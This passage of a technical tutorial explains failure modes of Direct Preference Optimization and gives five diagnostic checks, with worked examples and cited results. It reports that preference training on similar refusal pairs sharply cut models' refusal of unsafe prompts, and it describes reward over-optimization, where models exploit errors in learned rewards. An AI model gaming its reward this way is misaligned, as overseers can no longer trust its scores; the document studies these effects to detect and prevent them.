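This effect requires shared parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's likelihood when its true win rate exceeds the rate the model implies. Most prompts have only one pair, so the winner's observed win rate is 1, higher than any rate the model can imply. If each answer had its own logit, every step would raise the winner's likelihood.

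### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the likelihood of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds with a single prompt, where the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

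This can happen because of the geometry of the output layer. A token's logit is the inner product of the network's internal state and a fixed vector for that token. In a one-dimensional example, the vectors are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", and the internal state is h, so the logits are −2h, −h and h. Raising "No" relative to "Never" requires a larger h, which lowers the logit of "No" and raises that of "Yes". In general, an update moves the state along the difference between the winner's and the loser's vectors. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may raise the logit of an unrelated or opposite token.

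For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states along the two answers. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512. Training on low-scoring groups raised the likelihood of the preferred answers. Training on high-scoring groups lowered it, and higher scores led to larger drops. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

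Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of each model's own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pair gave no information about refusing versus complying. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

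### Over-optimization

In RLHF, optimizing a learned reward model for too long makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled the data for a second reward model and then scored the policies that they optimized against the second one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

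score = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The score rises until d = exp(a/b − 1), then falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same shape without a reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a low β often peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was less affected than the other two methods. The formula by Gao and colleagues fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well.

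This decline could not occur if the trained models were exact optima for the judges' true reward. The optimal policy's average reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so lowering β never reduces the average reward. It also never reduces the win rate against a fixed answer, because that increases with the reward. If quality falls, the implicit reward must differ from the judges' reward on the texts the model writes.

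In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) asked whether training should keep the preferred answers likely. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using UltraFeedback and a private set of more than 100,000 preference pairs. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with other models' answers.

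The best results came when the preferred answers had a medium likelihood. Neither a higher likelihood nor a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers reliably helped. For DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. Models that kept the preferred answers likely did better on factual questions, while the others wrote more varied text. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers mattered only when it changed their likelihood.

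Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that training should stop, a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens and a fall in their total probability. With DPO and IPO, the entropy rose at first, and quality often peaked when it began to fall. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising but the total probability fell, so the model drew more often from unlikely tokens. Both signs are easy to monitor, but an optimal policy can also have lower entropy than its reference, so falling entropy alone doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

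### The reward–generation gap

A model generates text from left to right, so a poor opening can spoil the rest of the answer. DPO's implicit reward sums the token log-ratios with equal weight, so the first few contribute little to the total in a long answer. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that training can therefore separate the rewards of two whole answers without making the model produce the better opening.

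This gap does not exist at the exact optimum, because every token's log-ratio is already its advantage. It concerns what a model learns from limited data. To see how early in an answer quality differs, Xiao and colleagues cut both answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points and had a model complete them. A reward model gave higher ratings to completions of openings from the preferred answers, even when the openings were short, and the difference leveled off as the openings got longer.

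Their method, POET, shortens the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original label. They prove that training on equal-length openings has the same optimum as ordinary DPO. But in the proof, judges compare openings by the reward so far plus the soft value of what can follow, whereas POET reuses judgments of whole answers. In the running example, cutting ab and ac to the length of S leaves "a" in both cases. The soft value of "a" is ln 2.5, so by the theorem "a" should beat S with probability 0.71. In the reused labels, ab beats S with probability 0.8 and ac does with probability 0.5. If both pairs are equally common, the optimal policy under POET therefore writes "a" with the average probability, 0.65, instead of 0.71.

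This difference may be small in practice. When Xiao and colleagues completed the shortened answers again, the ranking of the pair stayed the same in 91% to 98% of cases. POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% with Mistral 7B and from 16.9% to 28.4% with Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Some of the gains may come from the equal lengths, which also prevent the model from using length as a cue.

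### Check 1: Compare implicit rewards with held-out preferences

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, a fact that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also uses. The two models' probabilities alone therefore can't show whether training found the right reward. Checking this requires outside judgments or scores, preferably in the same units as the implicit reward, which for DPO are log-odds.

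The check uses pairs that were not in the training data, with the two answers labeled y₁ and y₂ at random. For each pair, z is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, averaged over tokens if the loss was, and pairs with similar z are grouped. If a DPO model matches the prediction, judges prefer y₁ in a fraction σ(z) of the pairs in each group. For IPO the fraction is ½ + z, provided that a single reward fits the preferences. For SLiC, only the sign of z is informative.

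If the judges' preference rates are closer to one half than predicted, the model is overconfident, perhaps because each training pair had a single label. If they are further from one half, training probably stopped early or β was too small for the number of steps. It also helps to repeat the test on pairs of the model's own answers. If the model passes on the original kind of pairs but fails on its own answers, it has moved to text that the data did not cover. A poor fit even on the training pairs suggests cyclic preferences or a network that cannot express the optimum.

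Accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, is a weaker test. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

Even the exact optimum can favor the rejected answer if the reference model does so strongly enough, so raw likelihoods are the wrong quantity to compare. RLHF's optimum can also favor the rejected answer, and the derivation of DPO doesn't assume otherwise. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in this case.

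### Check 2: Average the probability ratio over reference samples

Sample answers from the reference and average π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The expected value is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

The trained model's probability divided by the reference's, averaged over samples from the reference, has an expected value of 1 for every policy that the reference covers, so passing this check gives no information about the reward. An average clearly above 1 points to an error in the code, such as leaving out the end token or sampling the reference at a different temperature from the one used for scoring. An average below 1 can have the same causes, or the model's probability may have moved to text missing from the sample. For example, if the reference almost never generates "ac" but the trained model generates it 97% of the time, a thousand reference samples would probably contain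 no "ac", and the average would be about 0.03.

The test has a very high variance. If the log-ratios are roughly normal with variance s² under the reference, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is s²/2, and the ratio has variance e^(s²) − 1. At a divergence of 5, getting a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million samples. Song and colleagues measured divergences of 45 and 69 for their DPO models. At those values, no feasible number of samples would be enough, and the sample average would usually be far below 1. The identity also holds for the first few tokens of an answer, where the variance is lower, so it makes sense to start there.

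The average log-ratio on the same samples is much less noisy. For ordinary DPO, the theory predicts that this average equals the reference's average reward divided by β, minus ln Z(x). In the running example, that is 0.347 − 0.560 = −0.213, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

### Check 3: Regress log-ratios on reward and length

For ordinary DPO, the log-ratio should equal R(x, y)/β − ln Z(x). One can test this by collecting several answers to each prompt, scoring them, and regressing their log-ratios on score and length, with a separate intercept for each prompt. The coefficient on score should be 1/β, and the coefficient on length should be zero.

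A score coefficient below 1/β suggests that training stopped early, although errors in the scores also reduce it. A nonzero length coefficient means that the model favors longer or shorter answers beyond what the score reflects. Running the regression separately on the dataset's answers and the model's own answers helps, because Park and colleagues found a strong relationship with length only in the model's own answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the log-ratio in smaller models and in models trained with a high β, which kept them close to the reference.

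Averaging in the training code also produces a nonzero length coefficient. For the averaged optimum of the running example, this regression gives coefficients of −0.84 for length and 2 for the score, instead of 0 and 1. If the developer did not intend to average, the next check can confirm that the code is averaging.

### Check 4: Test the averaged formula

For an averaged loss, first estimate the per-token baseline c(x) from N reference samples by solving

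(1/N) Σ_i exp( |y_i| (R(x, y_i) − c) / β ) = 1.

The next step is to plot β times each answer's log-ratio per token against its reward. The points should lie on a line with slope 1 that crosses zero where the reward equals c.

Suppose a model trained on the running example with averaged DPO and β = 1 has the probabilities below. Eight reference samples (four S, two ab and two ac) give c = 0.844.

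| Completion | Model | Log-ratio | Log-ratio per token | Predicted per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.84 |
| ab | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| ac | 0.10 | −0.92 | −0.46 | −0.84 |

S and ac have the same reward. Their log-ratios per token are nearly equal, but their total log-ratios are not, so the model follows the averaged formula rather than the ordinary one. From reward 0 to reward ln 4, the log-ratio per token rises by about 0.92, or two-thirds of the predicted 1.39. The averaged optimum for a reward two-thirds as large gives S, ab and ac probabilities of 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09, which are very close to this model's. Training was most likely moving toward the averaged optimum and stopped early.

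The estimate of c depends heavily on a few good answers. If the sample had contained five S and only one ab, the estimate would have been 0.61. With long answers, the exponent is so large that one sample can dominate the sum. In that case, one can fit the line with a free intercept for each prompt and test only the slope. If the slope is right but all the points lie below the predicted line, either the estimate of c is too low or the model has put probability on text outside the sample.

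### Check 5: Sample the trained model

The final check compares the average reward, length and KL divergence of the trained model's answers with their predicted values. The predictions are computed from weighted averages over reference samples, with weights of exp(R/β) for ordinary DPO or exp(|y|(R − c)/β) for an averaged loss. The trained model's KL divergence is the average log-ratio of its own answers. The reward should come from a source not used in training, since the model may exploit errors in the scores used to label its training data.

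If both the reward and the divergence are lower than predicted, training stopped too early. If the reward is lower but the divergence is higher, the model has moved to text on which its implicit reward is wrong, as happens in over-optimization. If the model's answers are too long but the third check gave a reasonable result on the dataset's own answers, the model has probably extrapolated a preference for length. The prediction itself is unreliable when few reference samples resemble the model's answers, because those few carry nearly all the weight.

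For the model in the last table, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | Average length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary DPO optimum | 0.79 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Averaged DPO optimum | 1.02 | 1.79 | 0.54 |

By these figures, the model looks like a nearly perfect result of ordinary DPO, and its J is only 0.008 below the maximum. Only the comparison of S with ac in the fourth check shows that training was moving the model toward a different optimum.
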